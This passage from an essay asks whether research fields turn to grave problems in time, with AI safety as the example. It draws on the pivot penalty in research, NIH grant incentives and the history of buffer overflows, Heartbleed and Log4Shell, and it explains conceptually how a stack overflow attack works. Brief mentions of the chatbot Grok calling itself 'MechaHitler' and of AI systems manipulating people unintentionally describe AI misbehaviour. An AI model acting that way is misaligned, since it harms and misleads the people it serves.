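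Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems, those that leaders can easily see, may have little value or even do harm. Suppose leaders will release a powerful AI system as soon as they know of no open problem. If researchers solve the last legible problem in 2030 instead of 2035, they lose five years in which they could have worked on the illegible ones. Dai would rather people made illegible problems legible, which he thinks is almost as good as solving them. He also expects researchers and funders to neglect illegible problems, so a field could turn promptly to every legible problem and still miss the most important ones.

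When asked for examples of legible problems, Dai mentioned AI systems that help with terrorism or express a wish to cause human extinction. His *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists many that he considers less legible. For example, AI systems could manipulate people unintentionally, or give them power that corrupts them. He doubts that anyone could make all of these problems legible to the people who matter, even with great effort. He suggests that it might be more effective to persuade leaders that there are probably important problems they cannot understand.

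Many replies disputed Dai's assumption that leaders would wait. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to make companies deploy a system even if somebody had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe.

If these commenters are right, solving a legible problem does not bring deployment forward, and Dai's reason for avoiding such work largely disappears. In the example above, leaders would release the system in 2030 anyway, and solving the visible problem would make it safer. But the same reply weakens Shah's argument, which relies on developers being careful. In the comments on his summary, Shah said that conversations with AI governance researchers had made him less optimistic about overcoming races between developers, though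 he remained broadly optimistic. Dai answered his critics by limiting his argument to whichever problems would delay deployment.

Another reply was that the best time to work on a problem may be when it has just become legible, because researchers can then run experiments on it. Dai anticipated a related answer from Christiano, that solving a legible problem can provide the knowledge and skills needed to solve an illegible one. Wentworth agreed with much of Dai's post but worried less about false confidence than about methods that solve legible problems by making illegible ones worse. His main example was human feedback.

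Legibility also varies with the audience. Some AI safety researchers find it obvious that people could gradually lose power to AI systems even without a takeover, while others think the danger disappears once AI systems do what people want. One commenter suspected that Dai and his opponents mainly disagree about which problems will become legible on their own. Many researchers who work on present systems expect alignment problems to become more apparent to everyone as AI improves, but Dai does not expect this of the philosophical problems that concern him most.

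### Where the two sides part

The first disagreement is about what triggers a response. Shah expects strong evidence of a grave problem to be enough, Yudkowsky expects people to go on disputing the evidence, and many of Dai's critics think competition matters more than evidence. Low statistical power and misidentified cell lines are good tests of whether evidence is enough, because scientists had clear evidence of both flaws. Software security shows what major attacks add to such evidence, and reward hacking shows whether researchers respond when a flaw spoils the product. Cryptography bears on whether a field needs a visible disaster before it responds.

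The two sides also disagree about how deep the response goes. Work on adversarial examples can show whether a large amount of research removes the cause of a problem or produces a series of failed defences. Researchers may also have taken up only the parts of the problem that were easiest to define and measure. Either repeated failure or this selective focus would support the objection that the fixes are superficial, even if the field had responded quickly.

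The hardest of these disputes to settle from history is whether the response comes in time. In software security and cryptography, we can compare the lag before the field responded with the harm done in the meantime. But in all of these cases people could fail and try again, so none of them shows how a field would handle a problem that first appears as a catastrophe. Researchers would have to act on such a problem beforehand, using theory or evidence from weaker systems, and cryptography is the closest precedent among the cases.

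## What it costs researchers to change subject

Shah and his critics mostly argue about whether researchers will recognize a grave problem in time and agree that it is urgent. Economists who study science say that a researcher may recognize the problem and still avoid it, because their years of training, reputation and grants are in another subject. On this view, researchers choose subjects based on money, career prospects and the skills they already have, so few will take up a newly visible problem unless the rewards change too.

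### The pivot penalty

The largest measurement of this cost comes from Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The pivot penalty in research*, which *Nature* published in 2025. They wanted to know how far a new paper lies from its author's earlier work, and they used the journals that each cites as a guide. For every author, they counted how often each journal appeared in the reference lists of the previous three years' papers. They did the same for the new paper. The distance, which they call pivot size, is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of counts, *a* and *b*:

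pivot size = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The numerator is the sum, over all journals, of the product of the two counts. Each term in the denominator is the square root of the sum of one list's squared counts. If an author's earlier papers cited journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times, and the new paper cites A 40 times and journal C 30 times, the similarity is 1,200 / (50 × 50) = 0.48 and the pivot size is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. The pivot size is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals as the earlier papers in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of them.

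In their main analysis of 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015, Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers that moved least from a researcher's earlier work, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those that moved furthest. Patents showed the same pattern, and the penalty for larger moves has grown over the past five decades.

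Some of that gap reflects which researchers change subject rather than how the change affects their work. For instance, researchers whose work is going badly have more reason to try something else, and they might have written few hits anyway. Comparing papers by the same researcher removes such differences between people, and the gap then shrinks but does not disappear.

An anonymous reviewer of an earlier draft raised other doubts, which Kao and Reinstein (2025) summarized in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* for The Unjournal, an organization that commissions public reviews of research. The reviewer asked whether the rewards for a big move might come later, whether journals' changing preferences might explain the result, and why the measure used journals rather than fields. The last doubt is fairly well answered, because the penalty remained when Hill and colleagues replaced some 40,000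 journals with 154 broad fields. The question about timing is harder to dismiss, because other studies have found that people who cross disciplines often get recognition late.

The penalty is probably smaller for some reliability problems than the headline figures. A machine learning researcher who stops improving image classifiers and starts studying how they fail will still cite papers from many of the same conferences, so the measured change of subject is small. Moving from image classifiers to how governments should oversee AI is a much bigger change. If the penalty deters researchers, a field is likely to start with the parts of a problem that resemble its existing work, and may never get to the rest.

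### Retractions and a pandemic

Researchers usually choose when to change subject, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the change itself. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for outside events that pushed people away from a subject or pulled them towards one.

To study researchers who were pushed away from a subject, they used retractions, in which a journal withdraws a published paper, usually because of error or fraud. They matched a public list of retractions to their own database and found 13,455 retracted papers. They compared researchers who had built on a paper before its retraction with similar researchers who had not. After the retraction, those who had built on the paper moved further from their earlier work, and the influence of their papers fell.

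Retractions are also the closest thing in the study to a reliability problem, since people learn from each one that a finding they relied on is unsound. The discovery harmed researchers who had relied on the finding, even though someone else had made the mistake. That gives anyone whose work rests on a doubtful method a reason not to examine it too closely.

COVID-19 drew researchers to a new subject. By May 2020, a few months after scientists identified the virus, 4.5% of all new scientific papers were about it. Hill and colleagues counted about 95,500 such papers in 2020, including only those that mentioned the disease or the virus in the title or abstract. Some researchers barely had to change subject. One example in the study has a pivot size of 0.18, while another has a pivot size of 0.95, which means leaving nearly all of one's usual literature behind.

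A noticeable share of all scientific research shifted within months to a grave problem that everybody could see. This is strong evidence that researchers are not too set in their ways to respond at all. As Shah expected, people did not ignore compelling evidence of a terrible danger.

But almost every condition favoured a move into COVID-19 research. Funders offered new money, journals published papers quickly, and readers wanted them. Lockdowns had also closed many laboratories, so the researchers who worked in them had less to give up by switching. Visibility, harm and reward all rose at once, so the episode can't show which of them led researchers to switch. The virus also wasn't a flaw in the researchers' own products, so nobody had to admit that their earlier results were wrong in order to study it.

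According to the summary by Nature Asia (2025), COVID-19 papers generally had a high impact because demand for information was so great, but their impact fell markedly the further an author had moved from earlier work.

This matters for Gleave's point that hundreds of times more people will work on AI safety later, which in Cotton-Barratt's model makes early work less valuable. If 10,000 researcher-years come from people who have moved a very long way from their old subjects, and the hit rates are a fair guide to the value of their work, each year counts for about 0.3 of a specialist's year (2.2 / 7.4). The total is then equivalent to about 3,000 specialist years, and an extra year of specialist work is worth a little over three times as much as the simple count implies. The true correction is probably smaller, because citations are a poor measure of progress on a problem and most newcomers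 move less far than this. Even after the correction, the newcomers would contribute far more in total than a few enthusiasts could.

### After SARS

A surge in research counts as a pivot only if it lasts. The COVID-19 data in the pivot penalty study stop at the end of 2020, but there is a longer record for SARS, an earlier coronavirus. SARS killed almost 800 people, mostly in Asia, before health authorities contained it in the summer of 2003.

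Coronaviruses were a minor specialism before the SARS outbreak of 2003. The number of papers on them jumped after the outbreak, then fell over several years as SARS did not return. It rose again after 2012, when a related disease, MERS, appeared in the Middle East. Research funding followed a similar pattern. The number of papers never fell back to its level before 2003, but biomedical research as a whole was growing quickly, so coronavirus papers held up less well as a share of the field.

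Peter Hotez, a vaccine researcher in Texas, said in 2020 that his group had a SARS vaccine ready for human trials in 2016 but couldn't find anyone to pay for the trials. The disease was gone by then, and neither investors nor funders saw much reason to continue.

A smaller group of researchers kept working on coronaviruses after most of the interest in SARS and MERS had gone. Scientists including Barney Graham and Jason McLellan found a way to hold the MERS virus's spike protein in the shape it has before it infects a cell, and published the method in 2017. Several of the main COVID-19 vaccines used the same change to the protein in 2020, so the response to COVID-19 was quick partly because of this research. John Snow's earlier work on cholera had been similarly useful in London.

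### The price of redirecting a scientist

If making a problem visible doesn't draw enough researchers to it, funders can try paying them to change subject. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money that takes, using data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Scientists can ask the NIH to fund almost any project, but the agency also publishes requests for applications, which set money aside for topics it has chosen. Myers compared the wording of each request with that of scientists' earlier work to see how far applicants would have to move from their usual topics.

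Lecture slides by Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, show that many scientists did not apply for targeted grants, even though applicants were more likely to win them than ordinary grants and the awards were larger. If changing topic cost nothing, scientists would have kept applying until the targeted grants were no more attractive than ordinary ones. The advantage they passed up therefore measures what changing topic would have cost them.

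The estimate also has to allow for competition. A large amount of funding attracts scientists, but some are put off because they expect it to attract rivals too. Without a correction, the estimate would understate how much money attracts scientists. Myers therefore first estimated how many rivals each scientist would expect, and then how likely the scientist was to apply given that expectation.

Even with this correction, scientists responded weakly to money. Myers puts the elasticity at about 0.1, which means that 10% more funding changes the similarity of the work scientists will take on by about 1%. According to the abstract of a 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The draft calls a move of that size qualitatively small.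 Dinerstein's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (2019) gives the example of a move about this size as a scientist switching from a vaccine for one virus to a vaccine for another, with the same animal and the same approach.

Scientists are much more likely to apply when a request is close to their own topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to a request had roughly 100 times as large an effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile. Most people who answer a call for work on a new problem will therefore already be working on something close to it.

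Myers found that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because the scientists who pursue them are more productive. Dinerstein wrote in a summary of the draft that many grant winners went back to their old interests when the money ran out, but Myers reported in later slides that the changes of direction persist. If they do persist, a funder may only have to pay for the move once, which would make a temporary programme much more useful than the record after SARS suggests.

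The figures come from biomedicine, where changing topic can mean new equipment, new animals and new permits. Someone who works mainly with computers probably has less to replace, but skills and reputation are harder to transfer in any field. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* found that researchers got about 25.7% more citations per paper for each standard deviation increase in specialization, and that this reward was smaller later in their careers.

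Grants can also change what scientists promise more than what they do. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared project descriptions with the resulting papers in large European Union and NIH programmes. The funders' priorities clearly changed the descriptions but had a more moderate effect on the papers. Counting grants labelled as work on a reliability problem could therefore exaggerate how far a field has turned to that problem.

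Risk, as well as money, can lead researchers to change subject. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) found that American scientists moved to new topics in response to tensions between the United States and China. During those years the Department of Justice ran its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that made some research and collaboration feel risky. These scientists did not need the offer of a bigger grant to move, so making an existing subject less safe to work on may be a cheaper way to move researchers than making a new one attractive.

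### New people in place of old ones

All these estimates concern researchers who already have a subject. A field can also change without anyone switching, if newcomers choose different subjects while established researchers keep theirs.

Machine learning itself changed partly in this way. In 2012 a program called AlexNet did far better than its rivals at recognizing images, using a neural network with many layers, an approach most of the field had regarded as impractical. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, in the decade before the change. It scored how closely the text of each researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones, from 0 to 100.

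After the change, researchers who stuck to their old work published more but had less impact. Ten extra points of similarity to their earlier work were associated with about 0.3 more papers a year at the two conferences and a citation rank about two percentage points lower. Researchers who had been successful before or worked in established teams adapted more slowly, which left an opening for people of lower standing even though the established researchers were still there. Bao and colleagues compare this with a finding by Pierre Azoulay and others that outsiders move into a field after its star scientists die.

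Researchers who moved did better here, apparently the reverse of the pivot penalty, but they stayed within two conferences and mostly took up a method that those conferences were coming to favour. Many in the larger study left their usual literature altogether. The comparison also covers only people who still got papers accepted at the two conferences, although Bao and colleagues checked whether this could explain the result and concluded that it did not.

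Leading advocates of the new method also founded their own conference, ICLR, in 2013, and over the next decade the topics at ICML and NeurIPS grew steadily more like those at ICLR. A small group that can't get its work accepted in the usual venues may be able to change its field by starting a new conference.

The example of neural networks is only partly reassuring for reliability problems, because neural networks won by scoring better on a test that everyone already used. Any ambitious student could see that the new method was the way to get results. But a student who works on a reliability problem may have nothing to show on the measures that referees and employers look at. For students to take up these problems, either the rewards have to change first or the students have to care enough to do without them.

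*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes were at a disadvantage in admissions if they wanted to change discipline, even before they had a reputation to lose. Those who got in were less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptional work. A recommendation from somebody who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage in admissions. Such recommendations are scarce when a subject is new, because few senior people work on it. Early enthusiasts for a neglected problem may therefore matter for recommending and supervising newcomers as well as for their own papers.

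Changing subject carries a similar risk in the years after graduation. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, published in *Nature Communications*, found that the most productive scientists changed topic less often than others in roughly the first twelve years of their careers, and more often after that. Early switching may be a sign of trouble rather than its cause, since people also leave topics when they are making no progress. Either way, a young researcher who looks at successful colleagues will mostly see people who stayed with their topics.

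Change through newcomers is also slow. A doctorate takes several years, so students who enter a field because of a public failure will publish most of their work long after it. That may be soon enough for a flaw that does damage over decades, but not for one that has to be fixed within two or three years. So when safety papers come from outside dedicated AI safety groups, it matters whether their authors are established researchers who changed subject or new researchers who started in safety.

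### Reassigned staff and AI researchers

University scientists mostly choose their own subjects, but a company can tell its staff to work on something else. This may explain a pattern in the pivot penalty study's patent data, where inventors tended to make either very small or very large changes of subject. Hill and colleagues suggest that managers direct their teams either to continue in an existing area or to enter a new one. A company that decides a flaw is urgent could quickly assign many engineers to it, without waiting for any of them to win a grant.

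Managers can reassign engineers who are reluctant to change subject, but those engineers will still lack experience in the new one. Patents also show the pivot penalty, so reassigned inventors do less influential work the further they move from their previous subject. Reassignment lets a company respond quickly, but managers have other uses for the same engineers, so whether they reassign them depends on what the company stands to gain or lose.

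AI systems that do research could make it easier for researchers to change subject. An AI system has no career tied to an earlier subject, and it can search an unfamiliar literature and write the code for a first experiment in far less time than a person would need to learn the subject. If lack of expertise explains most of the pivot penalty, this help should shrink it. That would strengthen the optimists' case, because researchers would lose less by turning to a problem late.

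The evidence from 2026 so far points the other way. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study of 41 million papers that James Evans of the University of Chicago and colleagues published in *Nature* in January. Scientists who used AI published over three times as many papers as those who did not, and their careers advanced faster. But AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. One likely reason is that established fields have more data for the tools to work on. Another is that a tool that speeds up all research also makes it more rewarding for scientists to continue the work they already know how to publish.

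The study looked at what scientists chose to do with AI, not how well they could do in a new subject with its help. It also covers work from before the AI agents of late 2026, which can carry out much longer tasks on their own. Changing subject may well have become easier since then. People still decide which problems the agents work on, and their choices depend on the same funders, employers and careers as before.

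## Software security: what changed after major attacks

A buffer overflow is a flaw that lets an attacker take over a machine by sending it too much text. Managers can assign engineers to an urgent flaw within weeks, but software companies took decades to do so for this one. Specialists described it in 1972, and a program that exploited it disrupted the internet in 1988. Microsoft, then the largest software company, didn't change how it worked until 2002, after further attacks had done far more damage. Programmers are still removing the cause of the flaw. The case is a good test of whether public harm is enough to make a field respond, because the harm was large and nobody seriously disputed its source.

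### How the attack works

A buffer is an area of memory that a program sets aside for data, such as a line of text from a user. Most operating systems are written in C, a language that does not stop a program from writing past the end of a buffer. Suppose a buffer has room for 512 characters and somebody sends 536. If the program doesn't check the length, the last 24 overwrite whatever comes next in memory.

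What comes next often includes a *return address*. A program consists of many small routines, and whenever one routine calls another, the computer stores the place where it should resume afterwards. An attacker can exploit this in four steps:

1. The attacker prepares a long input that contains machine instructions, usually a few that open a command line.
2. The program copies the whole input into the buffer, which puts the instructions into the machine's memory.
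3. The end of the input runs past the buffer and replaces the return address with the address of those instructions.
4. When the routine finishes, the computer looks up the return address, goes there and runs the attacker's instructions.

The instructions run with all the powers of the program that received them. Many programs that answer network requests have full control of their machines, so anyone who can send them a message may be able to gain the same control.

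### The Morris worm and CERT

In 1972, a study for the US Air Force by James P. Anderson described an operating system that did not check where it was copying users' data. *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008), a post on the blog Shostack + Friends, quotes the study's warning that the flaw could "permit the user to seize control of the machine". Multics, an operating system designed from the 1960s onward, already had essentially no buffer overflows because of its programming language and hardware protections. But UNIX and the C language spread much further, and C programmers had to write the checks themselves. The security researcher Steve Bellovin later recalled an overflow in a mid-1970s version of UNIX, which stored a user's typed input next to the marker showing whether that user had logged in.

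On the evening of 2 November 1988, a self-copying program, or worm, began spreading across the internet. *The Internet Worm* (Spafford, 1989) explained how it got into thousands of machines. The worm overflowed a buffer in *fingerd*, a program that gives out information about a computer's users, by sending it 536 characters. It also exploited a debugging option in a mail program and guessed passwords. It destroyed no data, but copies piled up on each machine until some could do nothing but run them. Investigators identified the author as Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell.

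A group at Berkeley had published temporary measures by five the morning after the worm struck, and had patches for all the flaws by that night. These fixes did not address the underlying causes. The flaw in fingerd came from *gets*, a standard C routine that reads input without checking its length. Spafford wrote that experienced programmers knew the danger of such routines but used them anyway, and that the forthcoming official C standard would include them. He expected similar flaws to appear as memories of the worm faded. The standard did not drop *gets* until 2011, 23 years after the worm.

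Yudkowsky's "law of continued failure" fits this episode well, since even the emergency response took a second incident. A workshop held after the worm recommended a permanent crisis centre, but nobody set one up immediately. On 29 November an intruder used a different flaw to get into a computer on the military part of the network. Officials cut the military network off from the rest, which caused two days of confusion. According to Spafford, this incident, so soon after the worm, prompted DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to found CERT, the Computer Emergency Response Team, at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT coordinated the response to emergencies, which could shorten the next one but didn't change how people wrote programs.

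### Research ten years later

In 1998, nine of CERT's 13 warnings involved buffer overflows. That year, Crispin Cowan, Calton Pu and colleagues published *StackGuard*, a defence that programmers could add without changing their programs. They modified a compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions, so that every routine places a value called a canary just before the return address. An overflow that reaches the return address has to overwrite the canary first. The routine checks the canary before it finishes, and if the value has changed, the program shuts down. The value is random, so an attacker can't easily include the right one in the input.

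Cowan and colleagues collected real attacks and tried them on vulnerable programs before and after recompiling the programs with StackGuard. After recompiling, none of the attacks gained control, although in one case the researchers also had to recompile a shared library that contained the flaw.

On the Bugtraq mailing list, Tim Newsham (1997) objected that StackGuard protected only the return address, so an attacker could still overwrite other important data. Cowan (1997) agreed the same day that it did not eliminate the problem, but said it stopped most of the attacks he had been able to get. Checking every use of every buffer would have removed the cause, but one compiler that did this made a test program 30 times slower. StackGuard did not remove the cause, but it was much better than the patches of 1988 because it protected against overflows that nobody had found yet.

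In the Shostack + Friends post, Adam Shostack credits this change, which took ten years, to a 1996 article in which a writer called Aleph One openly explained how to build such attacks. He believes that this discussion led compiler and operating system makers to add defences. StackGuard followed two years later, which supports his view. But Spafford had already printed the worm's instructions for fingerd in 1989, so a public demonstration alone was not enough. Aleph One's article gave attackers a method they could use against other programs, and by 1998 people had reported hundreds of such attacks. Researchers may have been responding to the steady stream of attacks more than to any one explanation or disaster.

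Cowan and colleagues suggest another reason in passing when they call new examples of buffer overflow attacks "not intellectually interesting", though critical to practical security. A researcher who finds another overflow has little to publish, however much damage it could do, but a defence against the whole class is a new idea and can make a good paper. DARPA also paid for part of the work on StackGuard, their defence, so the project did not rely on academic interest alone.

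Security research as a whole has since grown. Submissions to the four leading academic security conferences rose from 400 in 2000 to 3,908 in 2022, according to Davide Balzarotti's statistics in EURECOM's *System Security Circus* (2022). Accepted papers rose too. *Unveiling the Sentinels* (2023) lists 38 papers from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2013 and 147 in 2022. It also lists 47 papers from NDSS, another of the four conferences, in 2013, and NDSS Symposium's *2026 Accepted Papers* gives a total of 265.

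None of these figures is a share, so we cannot tell from them whether security takes up more of computer science than before, or memory errors more of security. *Who Shares What?* (Walter and Sauerwein, 2024) compared the subjects of 9,728 abstracts from four academic and six industry conferences. Preventing and detecting attacks were the most common subjects, with no clear trend over time. Those categories are too broad to pick out buffer overflows, so 1998 is only a rough date for the research surge. Almost all the growth in academic submissions came after 2000, too late to explain why industry changed course in 2002.

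### Why sellers shipped flawed software

By 2001 software companies had known about the buffer overflow for many years and had a cheap partial defence. *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (not the Anderson who wrote the 1972 study), explained their inaction. It argued that insecurity comes from bad incentives at least as much as from bad technology.

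One problem is that buyers cannot tell secure products from insecure ones. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average, $2,000. At that price, owners of good cars refuse to sell. Once buyers notice that only bad cars are for sale, the price falls to $1,000. In the same way, a company that spends money to secure its software cannot charge more for it if customers can't see the difference.

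Companies also gain a great deal by getting to market first. People want the operating system with the most programs, and developers write for the system with the most users, so an early lead tends to grow. Security checks delay a product and make work harder for the outside developers the company needs to attract. Anderson summarized the resulting policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and considered it perfectly rational in many such markets.

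The people who could prevent the harm often don't bear it either. Anderson's best evidence came from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless, and fraud became widespread. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud because they spent the money more effectively. The technology was similar, so the difference in who paid for fraud plausibly explains these results.

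Anderson also used arithmetic to explain why patching flaws one at a time favours the attacker. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, and a tester finds any particular bug about once in a billion hours. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender with 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only about 1%. (Anderson wrote 100,000 bugs and 10%, which doesn't match his other figures, but the argument still holds.) He thought defenders could overcome this disadvantage if one fix removed a large class of bugs, such as a new compiler that eliminated stack overflows.

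The paper helped start a new subject. Anderson and the economist Hal Varian organized its first workshop in June 2002, according to Anderson's later history, *Security Economics*. Anderson and Moore later called the subject a thriving discipline in *The Economics of Information Security*.

### Microsoft's change of course

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red exploited a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server software and infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. Microsoft had published a patch a month earlier, but many customers had not installed it. In September another worm, Nimda, spread through email, shared files and weaknesses in the same web server. The consulting firm Gartner then advised businesses hit by both worms to look for an alternative to the server.

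On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo on "Trustworthy Computing". He wrote that employees should choose security whenever they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems. Windows developers then stopped their normal work for about two months to take security training and review their code. In 2004 Microsoft made its Security Development Lifecycle compulsory. The Lifecycle required teams to consider likely attacks while designing a product, avoid dangerous C routines, run automatic checks and pass a security review before release.

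An institution that had long handled security badly did much better after a disaster, which contradicts the strong form of Yudkowsky's law. The change came within six months of Code Red, whereas the worm of 1988 had led to no comparable change at a large software company.

Anderson's account helps explain the difference. The 1988 worm mainly hit universities and laboratories and threatened nobody's sales. Code Red and Nimda hit paying customers, who learned something about the security of Microsoft's products that they couldn't have judged for themselves. A leading adviser told some of them to consider leaving. Microsoft had also already won the market for desktop operating systems, so it had less to gain from releasing products quickly and more to lose. By Anderson's reasoning, a company should turn to security at about this stage.

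The account does not fit perfectly. No law had made Microsoft liable for the damage, so most of the cost still fell on its customers. Based only on the cash machine example in Anderson's paper, we would have expected little to change. The threat to Microsoft's sales and reputation seems to have been enough to make it act. Visibility, harm and commercial risk rose together in 2001, and this was one company with an unusually powerful founder, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Some of the work also began before the memo. Microsoft released a compiler with a canary like StackGuard's in February 2002, and its engineers could hardly have built that in a month.

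The new rules did not remove the cause. In 2003 two more worms, Slammer and Blaster, spread through buffer overflows in Microsoft products. In 2019 Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer, reported that memory errors, which include buffer overflows, had made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year for over a decade. Microsoft had made attacks harder, but its programmers were still writing in C and C++ and making the same kinds of mistakes.

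Shah might answer that the flaw was tolerable, since people kept buying the software. But the people who decided to ship it did not have to clean up after the worms, so their decision is poor evidence that the harm was small.

### Memory-safe languages

A memory-safe language prevents a program from reading or writing outside the memory it is allowed to use. Java has offered this since the 1990s, but it is too slow or needs too many resources for many parts of an operating system. Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015, does much of the checking when a program is compiled, so the program runs about as fast as one written in C.

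The clearest results come from Android, Google's operating system for phones. Google (2024) reported that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in six years, as developers moved to memory-safe languages. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time.

When memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities, their ratio to other vulnerabilities fell about tenfold, from just over 3:1 to about 1:3. An increase in other flaws could explain this change by itself only if their number had grown about tenfold.

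Google wrote new code in safe languages and left most of its old code in place. This works because flaws are concentrated in recent code, while people have already found many of those in older code. Vander Stoep also reported that Android's Rust code had about a thousandth as many memory errors for its size as its C and C++ code. Some of that gap may come from differences in what the code does and how old it is, but the gap would probably still be large after accounting for them.

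Rust programs can still contain mistakes, partly because programmers can turn off some of Rust's checks in sections marked "unsafe", which low-level code sometimes needs. The Hacker News (2025) described a buffer overflow that Google found in one such section, in a program that reads image files. Google fixed it before any public release, and a separate defence in Android's memory system would have blocked an attack anyway.

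Vander Stoep's post presents Rust as a way to work faster and more safely. If that holds for other companies, the conflict Anderson describes between security and getting to market first largely disappears for new code, and Rust could spread without another disaster. A company with a lot of old C code and no staff who know Rust would still have to pay for the change.

### The dates and the lags

| Date | Event | Years since 1972 |
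|---|---|---|
| First description | The Air Force study, 1972 | 0 |
| Working demonstration | The Morris worm, 1988, at the latest | 16 |
| Public harm | The Morris worm, 1988 | 16 |
| Research surge | StackGuard and related work, about 1998 | about 26 |
| Fix in general use | Not yet, by late 2026 | 54 so far |

Two of these dates are debatable. If Bellovin remembers the UNIX flaw correctly, there was a working demonstration in the mid-1970s. And if public harm means serious losses for ordinary businesses, Code Red in 2001 is a better choice than the 1988 worm. By that definition, the surge in research came before the harm, so the harm can't have caused it.

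Most software companies waited until their own customers were suffering, whereas cryptographers have prepared for some attacks before anyone could carry them out. Microsoft changed its approach to security 30 years after buffer overflows were first described and 13 years after the Morris worm, but only six months after Code Red. New Android code now mostly has a fix that removes the cause, while a great deal of other software still relies on old C and C++ code.

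### Heartbleed and Log4Shell

Microsoft could pay to fix its own software, but much of the world's software also depends on free components that volunteers maintain. Two major flaws in such components show what happens when there is no seller to pay for repairs.

In April 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts the traffic of a large share of websites. A visitor's computer could send OpenSSL a short message, claim that it was long, and ask for it back. OpenSSL didn't check the claim and returned up to 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to the message in memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The cause was again a missing length check in C, 42 years after the Air Force study, though this time the program read past the end of a buffer rather than writing past it.

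Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Within weeks of the bug's disclosure, about a dozen large technology companies each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years to a new Core Infrastructure Initiative, run by the Linux Foundation. The initiative paid for more OpenSSL developers and a review of the code, and OpenSSL has had a paid team ever since. The wider programme did less well, and many other widely used components still relied on unpaid volunteers when the Open Source Security Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation, replaced it in 2020.

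Log4j is a software library that records events in Java programs. In December 2021 the public learned of Log4Shell, a flaw that let an attacker take over a server by getting it to record a short piece of text. Log4j treated part of the text as a command, fetched code from an address the attacker had chosen, and ran it. Using a memory-safe language, the best remedy for buffer overflows, would not have helped, because Java is already memory-safe. Two researchers had presented the general technique at a security conference in 2016, but nobody had fixed Log4j.

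The Log4j vulnerability prompted larger promises than Heartbleed had. The White House called a meeting in January 2022, and in May the Open Source Security Foundation published a plan to improve open-source software at a cost of about $150 million over two years. Companies initially pledged $30 million. The plan covered training, audits and the replacement of unsafe code across many projects, so it came closer to addressing the general problem than the response to Heartbleed had. But repairs spread slowly, and in July 2022 a US government review board predicted that vulnerable copies of Log4j would stay in use for a decade or longer because so many other programs contained it.

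In both cases companies provided money within months, and the flaw that had made the news got the quickest attention. The Heartbleed money did not prevent Log4Shell, since it went mainly to projects already known to be critical. Anderson's third problem also remained, because a company can build a profitable product on a free component and leave its upkeep to others. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is meant to change this by making manufacturers responsible for handling security flaws in the products they sell, including flaws in their free components.

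### AI-found flaws in 2026

AI has since made security flaws much easier to find. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, from the technology site Clubic, reported more than 100,000 new software vulnerabilities by mid-November 2026. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploited only about 1.4% of the flaws, but because the total more than doubled, the same share means more than twice as many exploited flaws.

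Repairs have not kept up everywhere. The AI company Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. In November 2026 *Infosecurity Magazine* described a critical review of the ledger by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, so about 4% had a recorded fix. That gap is very large, although some of the reports were probably recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger.

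Anderson's arithmetic shows why the shortage has moved from finding flaws to fixing them. His defender, with 10 million hours of testing a year, found 1% of the bugs. If AI supplied the equivalent of a billion hours a year, the defender would find about 63%, or some 630,000 bugs, in a year. Somebody would have to deal with every report. Anderson had joked that even his original defender would send so many reports that Microsoft would start filtering them out. In October 2026 Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws, more than in any previous full year, according to the journalist Brian Krebs. Few volunteer projects have enough people to handle that many.

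## Cryptography: a field that prepared before the harm

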